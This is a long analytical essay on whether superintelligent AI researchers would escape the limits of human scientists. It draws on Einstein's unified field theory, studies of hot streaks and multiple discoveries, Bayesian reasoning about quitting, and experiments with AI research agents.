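On his blog Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith argued in 2026 that AI removes the burden of knowledge altogether, because it can absorb a whole literature, reach the frontier very quickly and change direction more easily than a person. Smith adds that AI already combines results from distant parts of mathematics in ways that no human mathematician would have tried. In Jones's model, a single mind would then cover much more of the circle, so it should have more ideas and need fewer colleagues. Smith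 concedes that AI may be progressing more slowly on open-ended conceptual work, for which people may still be needed.

His main example is an OpenAI study of genes and brain disease. Thousands of AI agents each took one gene disruption from an atlas of the mouse brain, analysed how cells responded, searched the literature and proposed an explanation. OpenAI estimated that people working through the disruptions one at a time would have needed months to a year. The agents reproduced findings from human analyses and suggested new leads, which biologists still have to test.

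This is strong evidence that an AI can read faster than people, but weaker evidence that it avoids specialising. The agents divided the work into small pieces, much as human teams do, and then combined their reports. An important idea that required thinking about two genes at once could have emerged only at that last step.

An AI that learns from scientists' papers may also learn their mistakes. Castellacci and colleagues cite Song and colleagues, who compared leading models from four companies on chemistry and physics. The correlation between the errors of any two models was above 0.8, which Song and colleagues attributed to overlap in the companies' training text. Retirement and new arrivals keep human scientists varied. Machines that neither age nor need teachers could lose this variety unless developers trained them on different material.

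### Remembering what it has learned

Reading a field quickly is useful only if the reader can retain what they read and build on it. A language model stores what it learned in training in its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. While working, it also uses its context, the text it can take into account at one time. Developers have usually kept the weights fixed once training ends, so the model can use a later discovery only while it remains in the context, unless the model writes it down.

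Suppose a model's context holds 750,000 words, which is only about a hundred papers of 7,500 words. If the model produces 20,000 words of notes and reasoning a day, it will fill the space in just over five weeks. A model that works a thousand times faster will fill it in less than an hour. Working faster therefore makes this limit more pressing, because the model does a decade of work in a few days and has a decade's worth of things to remember.

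Written notes help agents, as they help people. An agent can keep files, search them and pass them to other agents, and the reports in OpenAI's gene study served a similar purpose. But notes preserve only what the writer thought worth recording. An experienced researcher also develops a sense of which approaches tend to fail, and may not be able to put it into words.

To make such experience last, developers can train the model further on what it has learned. This takes computing power, and neural networks tend to lose older abilities when they train on new material, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Developers can reduce it by mixing old material with the new, but this requires more training. A system capable of continual learning would keep gaining lasting knowledge as it worked, without losing older abilities.

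Copying does not remove the difficulty. If a thousand copies work on different problems and each updates its own weights, there are soon a thousand different models. Keeping only copies of the best one discards what the other 999 learned, and merging their knowledge is harder than copying a single model. The copies could instead send each other notes, but reading them would take time, as it does for human scientists.

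These drawbacks come from a particular way of building AI and need not apply to others. A doctoral student remembers in June what went wrong in the laboratory in March, and a system that could not do the equivalent would hardly count as better than the best humans at research. So a superintelligence must have some way to learn from its own work. That learning might still take time and computing power, though probably far less than the decades each human generation spends on its education.

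## Staying too long with a failing idea

A researcher who never ages and remembers everything can still spend decades on an approach that does not work. Einstein searched for a unified field theory from about 1925 until his death in 1955. Historians have used his papers, letters and unpublished calculations to trace which ideas he gave up during those years and which he never did.

### What Einstein tried

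General relativity describes gravity as the curvature of space and time. Its central quantity is the metric, a four-by-four table of numbers at each point, from which physicists calculate distances and durations. The table is symmetric (the number in row 1, column 2 equals the one in row 2, column 1), so only ten of its sixteen numbers are independent. Electromagnetism is a separate field within curved spacetime, with its own equations, and is not part of the geometry.

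A unified field theory would derive gravity and electromagnetism from a single structure. According to *Hilbert's 'World Equations' and His Vision of a Unified Science*, theorists in the 1920s could change the field equations, change the geometry or add dimensions. Einstein also wanted particles such as electrons to emerge from the equations as smooth concentrations of the field. *Einstein and the Kaluza-Klein particle* reports that after about 1926 he hoped the right classical theory, in which nothing happens by chance, would undercut quantum mechanics.

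These were his main attempts:

| Years | Change to general relativity | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1925 | An asymmetric metric, with six extra numbers for the electric and magnetic fields | It gave no particles, and it treated positive and negative charge alike although a proton is much heavier than an electron |
| 1928–1931 | Distant parallelism: reference directions at every point, which make it possible to say whether arrows in distant places are parallel | The geometry allowed many different field equations, and one exact solution had uncharged masses at rest side by side without attracting each other |
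| 1931–1932 | Vectors with five components in a spacetime of four dimensions | It reproduced the known equations but explained neither particles nor quantum effects |
| 1932–1934 | Semivectors, a new kind of field, in place of the spinors that quantum physicists used for the electron | An apparent explanation of the electron and the proton was spurious |
| 1938–1943 | A fifth dimension | Einstein found no solutions that could represent particles |
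| 1945–1955 | An asymmetric metric again | Nobody found suitable particle solutions or a prediction that an experiment could test |

The programme looked promising from its first attempt, which used an asymmetric metric. Such a metric has six more components than a symmetric one, exactly enough for the three components of the electric field and the three of the magnetic field. But this match did not guarantee that the theory's equations would be correct.

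Semivectors seemed for a while to be a success. Einstein believed their equations explained why matter contains two kinds of particle with opposite charges and different masses. *The Epistemic Virtues of the Virtuous Theorist* (2020) recounts that he quickly dropped them once this explanation turned out to be wrong.

The five-dimensional theory goes back to the mathematician Theodor Kaluza, who had shown that general relativity with one more dimension contains the equations of electromagnetism. In the simplest version, nothing varies along the fifth dimension. Einstein and Wolfgang Pauli argued that this version could not contain the particles Einstein was looking for. Einstein also searched the full version, in which fields can vary along the fifth dimension, and found none.

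Einstein was therefore fairly quick to give up individual theories. Before 1945, he spent no more than about five years on any of them. In 1929, Pauli offered to bet that Einstein would abandon distant parallelism within a year. Einstein took about two, then wrote to Pauli to admit that Pauli had been right. But he never gave up the assumption behind all these theories, that a classical field underlies both matter and quantum effects. If that assumption was false, the theories would all fail, like the 5,000 papers in the earlier example that depend on one assumption. *Einstein's Unified Field Theory Program* (Sauer, 2007) accordingly treats them as a single programme.

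Other people made the same assumption and got no further. *On the History of Unified Field Theories* (Goenner, 2004) starts its account in 1914, and several theorists published proposals before Einstein published his in 1925. Erwin Schrödinger, a founder of quantum mechanics, worked on similar theories in the 1940s, as did groups in France. Einstein's personality alone can hardly explain why they all failed.

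### His growing trust in mathematics

Einstein continued partly because his idea of how to do physics had changed. In *Experiment and experience*, van Dongen (2013) describes Einstein's gradual move from empiricism, which bases knowledge on observation, towards realism, the view that theories can describe a reality beyond what anyone observes. N. P. Landsman, who reviewed the van Dongen book that contains this chapter, took the book's main point to be that Einstein shifted from physics, the strength of his youth, to pure mathematics.

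Einstein said in a 1933 lecture at Oxford that "the creative principle resides in mathematics" (quoted in Janssen 2012, *The Old Sage and the Young Turk*). He still thought experience was the only test of whether a piece of mathematics was useful in physics, but he no longer expected experience to suggest the theory.

Einstein based this view on his greatest success, general relativity, which had taken him years and which he could not have formulated without advanced geometry. *The Epistemic Virtues of the Virtuous Theorist* describes how he later used this experience to support a much more one-sided view of method. A single success is weak evidence that a method will work on other problems. Moreover, in 1915 he could check his equations against a known irregularity in Mercury's orbit. The only such check on his unified theories was nuclear data, which he lacked or ignored.

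Einstein's colleagues warned him. According to *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021), many of them did not accept that mathematical unification had been a success. The younger quantum physicists had admired him for special relativity, which he had based on what observers can measure, and they thought he had abandoned his own best method.

### Three papers from the barren years

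The story of thirty barren years leaves out three papers from 1935 and 1936, whose importance became clear only later.

In May 1935, Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen published an argument that quantum mechanics is incomplete. It concerned two particles whose properties stay correlated however far apart they are, a phenomenon physicists now call entanglement. In 1964, John Bell showed how experiments could test the issue. The results went against the kind of theory Einstein had hoped for, but entanglement is now the basis of quantum computing.

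Einstein and Rosen also described a bridge between two regions of spacetime that year. Physicists now call such a bridge a wormhole and have written a great deal about it. Einstein and Rosen meant it as a model of a particle, so their paper came directly out of the search that supposedly produced nothing.

In 1936, Einstein published a short calculation of how a star's gravity can focus the light of another star behind it. He saw little chance that anyone would observe this. Astronomers found the first gravitational lens in 1979, though it was a galaxy rather than a star. They now use lensing to measure the mass of galaxies and find planets.

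If we include these papers, the thirty years split into gaps of about ten and eighteen years. The scientist in the earlier example, who averages one hit every twenty years, would have about a 40% chance of going eighteen years without one.

Late recognition also makes a dry spell harder to measure. Physicists paid little attention to the entanglement paper for decades, so a count of citations after ten years, like the one Sinatra and colleagues used, would largely miss it. A contemporary who judged Einstein in 1945 would likewise have underrated his previous decade. The unified theory is still not a success, but some theorists now use distant parallelism to reformulate gravity on its own, and they cite Einstein's 1928 papers. Von Hippel, however, had never seen anyone cite Einstein's work on unification.

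### The fit between scientist and problem

In *Einstein-Years*, von Hippel attributes Einstein's early success to his habit of taking other people's mathematics seriously as a description of the world. Von Hippel sees similar "signatures" in the work of other great theorists, whose tools from one period turn out to suit a later problem.

If success depends on the fit between scientist and problem, Einstein could be right in 1915 and wrong in 1930 without having become less able. He used semivectors roughly as he had used curved geometry, but this time the mathematics did not describe the world. But this explanation comes after the fact. If his unified theory had worked, one could say just as confidently that his experience had prepared him for it. A proper test would require predicting, from a scientist's earlier work, which future problems will suit them.

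The mathematician David Hilbert, by contrast, changed fields repeatedly. He worked on algebraic invariants until about 1893 and then on number theory. He turned to the foundations of geometry around 1898, to integral equations a few years later, to physics around 1912 and mainly to logic in the 1920s. Most of these periods produced lasting results. His work on integral equations led to the infinite-dimensional spaces later used to formulate quantum mechanics, a use he had not foreseen.

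Hilbert also tried to unify physics. In 1915, he proposed equations meant to cover gravity, electromagnetism and the structure of matter. According to *Hilbert's 'World Equations' and His Vision of a Unified Science*, he believed Einstein shared his concern. His theory of matter didn't work either, but he moved on.

Changing fields did not protect Hilbert from failure. In logic, he wanted a proof that mathematics is free of contradictions, but in 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that no such proof was possible in the form Hilbert had in mind. Hilbert is also a convenient example, because people remember the few who changed fields successfully. The Fields medallists published less when they changed fields. Larger samples are better evidence on whether variety helps.

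### Exploration before concentration

The first large study of hot streaks did not identify what starts them. *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2021) examined what the same 20,040 scientists, along with 2,128 artists and 4,337 film directors, worked on before and during a streak.

They first had to sort each person's work into topics. For a scientist, they linked any two papers that cited at least one source in common, and treated clusters of linked papers as topics. For artists, they used a neural network that groups images by style, and for directors, they compared plots and casts. They then measured variety with a quantity called entropy:

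H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …) ÷ log n

Here p₁ is the share of works on the first topic, p₂ the share on the second, and so on, and n is the number of works. H is 0 if all the works are on one topic and 1 if each is on a different topic. Ten papers split evenly between two topics give 0.30. The chemist John Fenn's H was 0.55 before his hot streak and 0.25 during it, when he concentrated on the technique that won him the Nobel Prize.

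For comparison, the team gave each hot streak a random starting point in the same career and repeated this 1,000 times. In all three occupations, people's work was more varied before a real streak, and less varied during it, than it was around the randomly placed streaks. For scientists, the differences were about 14 and 23 standard deviations, so chance is an implausible explanation. But with so many careers, even a modest effect can produce differences of that many standard deviations.

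The practical effect is modest. Among scientists, about 7.3% of the identified periods of exploration or concentration began together with a hot streak. When concentration followed exploration, the figure was 19.2% higher, or about 8.7%, so more than nine in ten scientists still did not start a hot streak then. The increase was 20.5% for artists and 13.8% for directors, from baselines of about 4%. A streak was less likely than the baseline when exploration did not lead to concentration, or when concentration did not follow exploration.

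Liu and colleagues also tested six other explanations on the scientists:

| Rival explanation | Result |
|---|---|
| One breakthrough leads to several papers | The most-cited paper was as likely to come after the second-most-cited as before it |
| A switch to a new topic | New topics were no more common at the start of a streak than in the randomised careers |
| Eminent co-authors | The most eminent co-author was about as eminent as expected |
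| A move to another institution | Moves were less common than expected |
| New funding | Neither the number of new grants nor the amount of money differed detectably |
| A topic that later becomes popular | The gain was negligible compared with the increase in the scientists' own impact |

None of these explains the streaks by itself, but this doesn't show that concentration causes them. A scientist who finds something promising has a good reason to stay with it, so the discovery may cause both the concentration and the citations. The team similarly suggests that exploration raises the chance of finding a good idea and that concentration then develops it. If so, a funder who forced scientists to concentrate at random moments would gain nothing.

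Scientists seem to choose the topic they concentrate on with some care. About 80% chose one they had already tried, but it was less likely than expected to be their most recent or most cited. They also explored in smaller teams and concentrated in larger ones, often with new collaborators.

Einstein's career loosely fits the pattern. By 1911, he had worked on light, molecules, the heat capacity of solids and relativity, and then he concentrated on gravity. After 1925, he tried many kinds of mathematics but kept nearly the same goal. By the team's measure, this might count as concentration without exploration, the sequence that made a hot streak less likely.

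### When quitting is right

It is tempting to assume that a superintelligence would simply have stopped sooner than Einstein. But the right time to stop depends on how hard the problem is. Suppose a researcher believes that an approach has a 50% chance of being sound, and that a sound approach would succeed with a probability of 10% in any given year. After n years without success, Bayes' rule gives:

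chance that the approach is sound = 0.9ⁿ ÷ (0.9ⁿ + 1)

Suppose a researcher initially gives an approach a 50% chance of being sound, and expects a sound approach to succeed with a probability of 10% a year. If the approach keeps failing, the chance that it is sound falls to 26% after ten years and 4% after thirty. If the researcher instead expects a sound approach to succeed with a probability of only 2% a year, the chance after thirty years is still 35%. Someone who considers a problem extremely hard therefore learns little from failing to solve it. And if the solution would be as valuable as a unified theory of physics, even a 4% chance may justify another year.

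By this standard, Einstein was not obviously irrational. His mistake, if he made one, was probably in his starting estimates, which he based on his experience with general relativity. A superintelligence should have better estimates, since it could compare thousands of past research programmes instead of relying on one success of its own. It would also lose less time by persisting, since a fast enough system would get through thirty years of fruitless work in days.

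Some copies of a superintelligent researcher could continue with the old approach while others tried new ones, just as other physicists pursued different ideas while Einstein worked on his unified field theory. This works only if some of the copies are willing to start from a different assumption.

### Copies that start from the same ideas

*Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, published by the online science magazine Asimov Press, argues that current AI systems probably can't abandon a failing idea. Developers train most machine-learning systems to predict a fixed set of data, which locks the systems into the concepts used to describe those data. One of the article's examples is William Farr, who mapped cholera deaths in Victorian London and found more of them in low-lying districts. He blamed foul air that collected there, but those districts were also closer to the contaminated Thames.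 An AI trained on his records might have found subtler patterns without discovering that contaminated water was the cause.

The example shows the limits of a dataset more than the limits of a reasoner. John Snow, a London doctor, made the case that water spread cholera by finding out which company supplied each household. A system that could ask for such information would not depend on Farr's categories, though it would first have to think of asking. Human experts also cling to concepts. Asimov Press recounts that Albert Michelson helped carry out the experiment that failed to detect the ether, but did not give up the idea of the ether.

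Some evidence on AI researchers comes from *AUTO-PSYCH* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), in which a system of AI agents proposed psychological theories and tested them on people recruited online. The agents had to explain why some sequences of coin flips look more random than others. They were all based on the same Google model and started with four theories adapted from the literature. The team ran the system three times from the same starting point, with three rounds of 40 participants in each run.

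All three runs found a theory that fitted the data better than the original four, although the third run's theory was only slightly better. In the first two runs' theories, people compare a sequence with a mental prototype of randomness, while in the third's they weigh the evidence that a fair coin produced it. Copies of one model can therefore reach different explanations, partly because each run collected its own data. But the winning theories were mostly cautious revisions of the agents' original four, and none introduced a new way of thinking about the problem. Prystawski and colleagues suggest that the instructions may have been too conservative, or that the original theories may already have been partly right.

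Another of the team's tests is some evidence that the agents can leave familiar concepts. The team generated artificial answers from four absurd rules, such as that a sequence looks more random the more heads it contains. The agents found close approximations of these rules, apparently even more accurately than they recovered ordinary theories. But the absurd rules were simple, and the agents could express them with features such as the number of heads. Special relativity required the much harder step of changing what physicists meant by time.

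The experiment provides little evidence about persistence. Each run had only three rounds, and collecting the data for a round took less than an hour. The runs were too short to show whether an agent would cling to a bad theory for the equivalent of decades.

### Restarts, critics and different models

The three runs give a rough measure of how much restarting can help. When the team fitted the theories to the data from all the runs, the best theory from the first run explained about 83% of the variation that any theory could explain. The best from the third run explained about 73%, and the best of the original four about 70%. Someone who ran the system only once and got the third run would have gained about 3 percentage points over the best original theory, instead of 13. Three runs are too few for a reliable estimate, but the difference is large given that it requires only starting again.

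Restarts help only if the fresh copies sometimes choose differently. Suppose each copy has a 90% chance of choosing the same dead end, independently of the others. The chance that every copy chooses it is 35% with ten copies and about 0.5% with fifty.

The system also has safeguards within each run. One agent criticises the leading theory by looking for mismatches between its predictions and the data, and another then proposes revisions. Einstein had able critics too, but he could decide whether to listen to them. Removing this loop of criticism and revision made the system notably worse at recovering known theories. The system also selects the questions on which the theories disagree most. It treats all the theories as equally likely when it does this, so an early favourite gets no special treatment.

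Evolutionary search maintains variety by keeping a population of candidate solutions, making altered copies of the better ones and discarding the worst. Some versions divide the population into groups that evolve separately for a while, so that one early success cannot displace everything else. Evolutionary search works best when a program can score candidates quickly and automatically. A half-finished theory of physics cannot be scored this way, and a program that discarded candidates for poor early results might discard the right one.

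Using models from different companies should add variety, but perhaps less than one would expect. Song and colleagues, in the comparison cited earlier, found correlations above 0.8 between the errors of leading models from four companies. For n models whose errors are equally variable and have the same correlation ρ, the number of independent models that would reduce random error as much is:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

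Four models with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent models, and adding more models with the same correlation would never raise that above 1.25. The correlation is between errors on chemistry and physics tasks, and proposals for new research may vary more. But if proposals are about as correlated, a thousand AI researchers from four companies would be much less diverse than a thousand physicists.

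Prystawski and colleagues also warn that if scientists consider only the theories that one set of agents proposes, they may overlook good ones that these agents are unlikely to think of. Running many copies is a partial remedy. If a copy has a one-in-a-million chance of proposing the right idea on each attempt, a million independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing it at least once. Someone would still have to recognise it among roughly a million more conventional proposals.

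## Missing evidence and missing mathematics

A researcher can have the right idea and still make no progress because the evidence needed to test it, or the mathematics needed to express it, does not exist yet. Changing direction doesn't help in that case, and more copies of the researcher help only if one of them can produce what is missing. A superintelligence might develop new mathematics by thinking, but a new measurement requires an instrument.

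### Faraday's flame and Einstein's geometry

In March 1862, Michael Faraday put a flame containing sodium between the poles of an electromagnet. He had discovered in 1845 that a magnetic field can rotate the polarisation of light passing through glass, and he wanted to know whether it could also change the light a flame gives off. Glowing sodium emits mostly yellow light at two close wavelengths, which appear as bright lines in a spectroscope. When Faraday switched on the magnet, he saw no change in the lines.

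The Dutch physicist Pieter Zeeman read about this attempt and repeated it in 1896. His diffraction grating, a surface with nearly 15,000 fine grooves to the inch, spread the light much further than Faraday's prism had, and he saw the lines broaden. His former teacher Hendrik Lorentz explained why. Charged particles vibrate inside the atoms, and a magnetic field changes their frequency:

change in frequency = eB ÷ 4πm

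B is the strength of the field, and e and m are the charge and mass of the particle. In a field of one tesla, about what Zeeman used, the frequency of yellow sodium light changes by one part in 36,000. A spectroscope that just separates the two sodium lines can detect differences of about one part in 1,000.

Repeating the experiment with the same spectroscope would never have worked, so Faraday had met a roadblock. He could not calculate how good an instrument he needed, because nobody had yet measured the electron's charge-to-mass ratio. Also in 1862, however, Hippolyte Fizeau observed interference in sodium light between beams whose paths differed by about 50,000 wavelengths, an arrangement sensitive enough, in principle, to show the effect. Someone who knew exactly what to look for might have found it 34 years early with existing optics.

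Einstein's problem in 1912 was mathematical. He had concluded that gravity changes the geometry of spacetime, but did not know how to describe a geometry that varies from place to place. Bernhard Riemann had laid the foundations in 1854, and later mathematicians had turned his ideas into a method of calculation. Einstein learned it from his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician. A commenter on *Einstein's Superpowers*, an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, counts this friendship as one of Einstein's strokes of luck.

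A superintelligence would not need this luck, since it could read Riemann. If Riemann had never lived, it could probably develop the geometry itself. Mateus Araújo made this point in a comment on Aaronson's post, noting that mathematicians had developed the geometry without experiments. Even with the right geometry, Einstein took three more years. His notebook shows that he considered nearly the right equations early on and rejected them because he wrongly thought they conflicted with Newton's theory for weak gravity. Better or faster thinking could have shortened that delay too.

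### Discoveries made more than once

If a discovery becomes possible when its last ingredient arrives, several people should often make it at about the same time. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that more than one person made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, for example, and Darwin and Wallace both thought of natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas reasoned that every generation contains able people, so the timing of a discovery must depend largely on what is already known.

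The sociologist Robert Merton (1961) studied 264 such cases in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*. Two people had made the same discovery in 179 of them, and three people in 51. The physicist Lord Kelvin took part in at least 32 multiple discoveries. Merton concluded that a genius does the work of many lesser scientists, who would eventually have made the same discoveries between them. On this view, even the absence of Kelvin would have delayed physics but not changed what physicists could discover.

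Multiple discoveries don't necessarily mean that any particular discovery was inevitable. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one at random. On average, 368 apples have one person reaching for them, 184 have two, and 61 have three. The model has three times as many doubles as triples, close to the 3.5 times in Merton's list. So chance alone could produce roughly the pattern Merton found.

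In Price's model, nobody reaches for the remaining 368 apples. If research works like this, more than a third of the discoveries possible at a given time go unmade because nobody tries them. A superintelligence that could make many more attempts would pick these up. With ten attempts per apple instead of one, only about one apple in 22,000 would be left. The superintelligence would then have to wait for new ingredients, unless it could produce them.

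Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, but people could have discovered them centuries earlier, since his work needed little more than pea plants and careful counting. Three botanists arrived at similar results in 1900, which makes it look as though the discovery had only just become possible.

Historians compiling these lists may also count two findings as one because they share a name. In *Energy Conservation as an Example of Simultaneous Discovery* (1959), Thomas Kuhn examined twelve people credited with discovering the conservation of energy and found that no two had said quite the same thing. General relativity hardly fits the pattern of simultaneous discovery, because Hilbert worked on its equations at the same time as Einstein but started from Einstein's ideas.

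When multiple discoveries are used as evidence about a superintelligence, the greatest weakness is the selection of cases. A list of multiple discoveries contains only discoveries that several people could make. Those people all had human brains, and most had similar educations. If Newton and Leibniz both needed the same earlier work, this shows that people like them needed it, but not whether a far better mathematician would have.

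### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky thinks that a superintelligence would need much less evidence. In *That Alien Message* (2008), he imagines a world of very intelligent people who receive a few short messages from outside their universe and work out a great deal about the physics there. He argues that humans use evidence very inefficiently, and that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

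His earlier essay *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007) gives an argument for this. Somebody asked Einstein what he would have thought if the 1919 eclipse observations had contradicted general relativity. He answered that he would have felt sorry for the dear Lord, because the theory was correct. Aaronson takes the reply as partly a joke, but Yudkowsky defends it. One bit of evidence halves the number of possible theories, so finding the right one among 100 million takes about 27 bits. Einstein could not have thought of the right equations without already having most of that evidence, and a little more would have justified his confidence.

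Einstein's later career is a problem for this argument. He also singled out distant parallelism from a huge number of possible theories, and it was wrong. He must have chosen it in large part for reasons other than evidence, such as a taste for certain kinds of mathematics. A theorist can therefore arrive at a very specific theory without enough evidence to justify it.

The falling apple also provides less information than it seems to. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity differs from Newton's theory by less than one part in a billion. Over a one-metre fall, the difference is less than a nanometre, far too small for a webcam to record. Yudkowsky allows for this, since he says only that the system would consider general relativity, perhaps as a less likely hypothesis than Newton's. This is a much weaker claim than saying the system would know the theory is true.

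Nineteenth-century astronomy shows how much this difference matters. In 1846, Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to explain why Uranus strayed from its predicted path. Astronomers found Neptune within one degree of that position. In 1859, he reported that Mercury's orbit was also drifting slightly, and again proposed unseen matter, this time near the Sun. There was none, and the drift came from an error in Newton's theory. Le Verrier had reasoned much the same way both times. A superintelligence might also have considered curved spacetime, but it would still have had reason to look for matter near the Sun.

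Pinker objected that scientists need data to know where in the space of theories to search. *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics*, a physicist's 2026 article in Science 2.0, puts more weight on testing a theory after the search. General relativity gave the right figure for Mercury's drift, 43 arcseconds per century, without any adjustment. But astronomers already knew about the drift, so physicists wanted a prediction of something nobody had yet seen. The theory also predicted that starlight would bend twice as much as a Newtonian estimate suggested.

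A theory fits the data equally well whether the data came before it or after, so it is not obvious that a successful prediction should count for more than a fit to known data. But someone may try many theories and keep one that fits the known data by chance. This risk grows with the number of theories tried, so a superintelligence that examined millions would need new observations more than Einstein did, unless it gave enough preference to simple theories.

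In *What Is The Role Of Intelligence In Science?*, the writer David Chapman recommends looking at what the best scientists do. Einstein's record partly supports both sides. General relativity, Zahavy's test case, shows how far he could get with few observations. But as the commenter on *Einstein's Superpowers* points out, the young Einstein usually started from a known but unexplained phenomenon, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He had no comparable anomaly to explain in his later work on unification.

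Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, give a mathematical form to the limit on inference. They define a frontier of statements that the training data make plausible without settling whether they are true. If each of these has a probability p of being true, given the data, then for any learning method:

expected discoveries ÷ expected falsehoods = p ÷ (1 − p)

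A model that proposes statements from the frontier will, on average, propose one falsehood for every discovery if p is 50%, and nine if p is 10%. A new measurement can change this ratio, but better reasoning about the same data does not. A better reasoner could still find truths that humans have missed outside the frontier, where the existing data already determine whether a statement is true.

The team also derived an upper limit on how often a model makes discoveries. The limit depends on the share of training statements that appear exactly once, because many one-off facts are a sign that many others are still unseen. If 20% of the statements appear once and p is 50%, a well-calibrated model's chance of stating a discovery is at most about 10% per attempt, ignoring sampling error. In experiments on materials and gene regulation, models made more discoveries when their training data contained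 more one-off facts. The discoveries were chemical formulas and DNA changes from after the models' knowledge cut-offs, much smaller steps than a new theory of gravity.

### Special relativity in 1862

Araújo claims that a superintelligence could have found special relativity in 1862. The theory assumes that the laws of physics and the speed of light are the same for everyone who moves at a constant velocity, so a clock moving at speed v runs slow by a factor of √(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light. In 1862, Maxwell had just found that his theory of electricity and magnetism predicted waves travelling at about 311,000 kilometres per second, within about 1.5% of the best direct measurement of the speed of light.

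| Ingredient | Date | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Aberration: the Earth's motion shifts the apparent positions of stars | 1728 | Measurement |
| Moving a magnet near a coil produces a current, as does moving the coil | 1831 | Measurement |
| Speed of light in flowing water | 1851 | Measurement |
| Equations for waves travelling at the speed of light | 1862 | Theory |
| No sign of the Earth's motion through the ether at a precision of one part in 100 million | 1887 | Measurement |
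| Electromagnetic waves in a laboratory | 1888 | Measurement |
| Setting distant clocks by light signals | 1900 | Concept |
| Formulas for converting times and distances between moving observers | 1904–1905 | Mathematics |

Einstein's account supports Araújo. He told the physicist Robert Shankland in 1950 that aberration and the speed of light in moving water had been enough for him. He also opened his 1905 paper with the magnet and the coil. All this was known by 1862. The historian Gerald Holton argued in 1969 that the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887, which failed to detect the ether, had little direct influence on Einstein.

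Other historians give more weight to the decades in between. Olivier Darrigol traces relativity to a long effort to explain electricity and light in moving bodies, in which Lorentz and Henri Poincaré did much of the work before Einstein. Peter Galison stresses the problem of synchronising distant clocks, which railways, mapmakers and the Swiss patent office where Einstein worked all dealt with. Maxwell's theory of 1862 was also much less compact than the version Einstein learned. Maxwell had derived it from a mechanical model of the ether, full of spinning vortices, and nobody had yet detected the waves it predicted.

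A reasoner in 1862 would have had little need for relativity, because the ether theory explained the known facts. The Earth moves around the Sun at about one ten-thousandth of the speed of light. In the ether theory of the time, effects of that size cancelled out, so experiments could reveal the ether only through effects the size of that ratio squared, about one part in 100 million. Maxwell himself thought these were too small to measure on Earth. According to John Norton's reconstruction, Einstein first spent a long time on theories in which the speed of light depends on its source. A reasoner in 1862 would have had even less reason than Einstein to trust Maxwell's equations over such theories.

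The measurement of 1887 did not settle the matter either. As Asimov Press recounts, Lorentz kept the ether by proposing that objects moving through it become shorter, which would hide the effect of their motion. The final version of his theory made the same predictions as Einstein's. Choosing between them required a new way of thinking about time, which a superintelligence could have supplied.

So Araújo is probably right that a superintelligence could have written down special relativity in 1862, but it would have been one hypothesis among several. The system could have designed an experiment to narrow them down, and physicists could perhaps have built it much sooner than 1887. Araújo makes the same claim about general relativity, which would have been 53 years early. That theory would have been easier to check, because Le Verrier had already published Mercury's drift. His figure was 38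 arcseconds per century, close enough to the theory's prediction of 43 for people to take it seriously.

### What thinking can supply

A superintelligence could also make discoveries by combining published results that nobody has put together. Some papers had reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, have unusually viscous blood. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson was the first to connect the two, and he proposed fish oil as a treatment. Old measurements can contain overlooked discoveries too. After Le Verrier's success, astronomers found that Jérôme Lalande had recorded Neptune in 1795 and taken it for a star.

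Swanson's idea still needed a clinical trial. Under Aaronson's post, a commenter called fred suggested that AIs could avoid waiting for the real world by testing their theories in virtual ones. Simulations can show what a theory implies, and they can replace many experiments where scientists already know the relevant laws. But a simulation follows whatever laws its builders give it, so it cannot reveal which laws nature follows.

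New instruments can reveal things that nobody had thought to ask about. The Technium's *Without a theory of intelligence* credits the microscope with the germ theory of disease, because it showed people a world they had not known existed. A superintelligence could design better instruments, but building and using them would still take time, however fast it thinks.

Einstein's unified theory probably lacked ingredients of this kind. When he started in 1925, physicists knew of gravity and electromagnetism but had not identified the strong and weak forces that act inside atomic nuclei. In the 1960s, theorists drew on decades of particle experiments to unify electromagnetism with the weak force rather than with gravity. A tireless Einstein with only the data of 1925 could hardly have known that he was trying to unify the wrong pair of forces.

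Gravity may still be in this position. Physicists have several mathematical frameworks for quantum gravity, including string theory, but as Science 2.0 notes, no experiment has shown which is right. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) describes another candidate, which the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran worked out in November 2026 with extensive help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The theory covers only empty space and reportedly gives finite answers where earlier calculations gave infinities. It also reproduces a known formula for the entropy of black holes. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems that the AI had introduced. Even if other physicists confirm the mathematics, the theory, like the others, will still need to be tested by measurement.

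### Models that have read only old books

Some developers have begun to train language models only on old text, which lets researchers test what a reasoner could have found with the knowledge of a given time. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) lists several such models and warns that telling a modern model to pretend it lives in the past does not reliably remove its later knowledge. One of the largest old-text models, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from before 1930. By then, physicists had published both relativity theories and most of quantum mechanics, so Talkie can't be used to test whether a model would discover them.

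GPT-1900 has an earlier cut-off, but its base version was trained on only 22 billion tokens. Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version trained further to reason about observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect and radioactive decay. This version scored 0.58 on the project's physics evaluation, and a later one did better. The results are weak evidence of rediscovery, because people who knew the later physics chose the puzzles. Physicists in 1900 had many unexplained results, and part of the difficulty was knowing which ones mattered.

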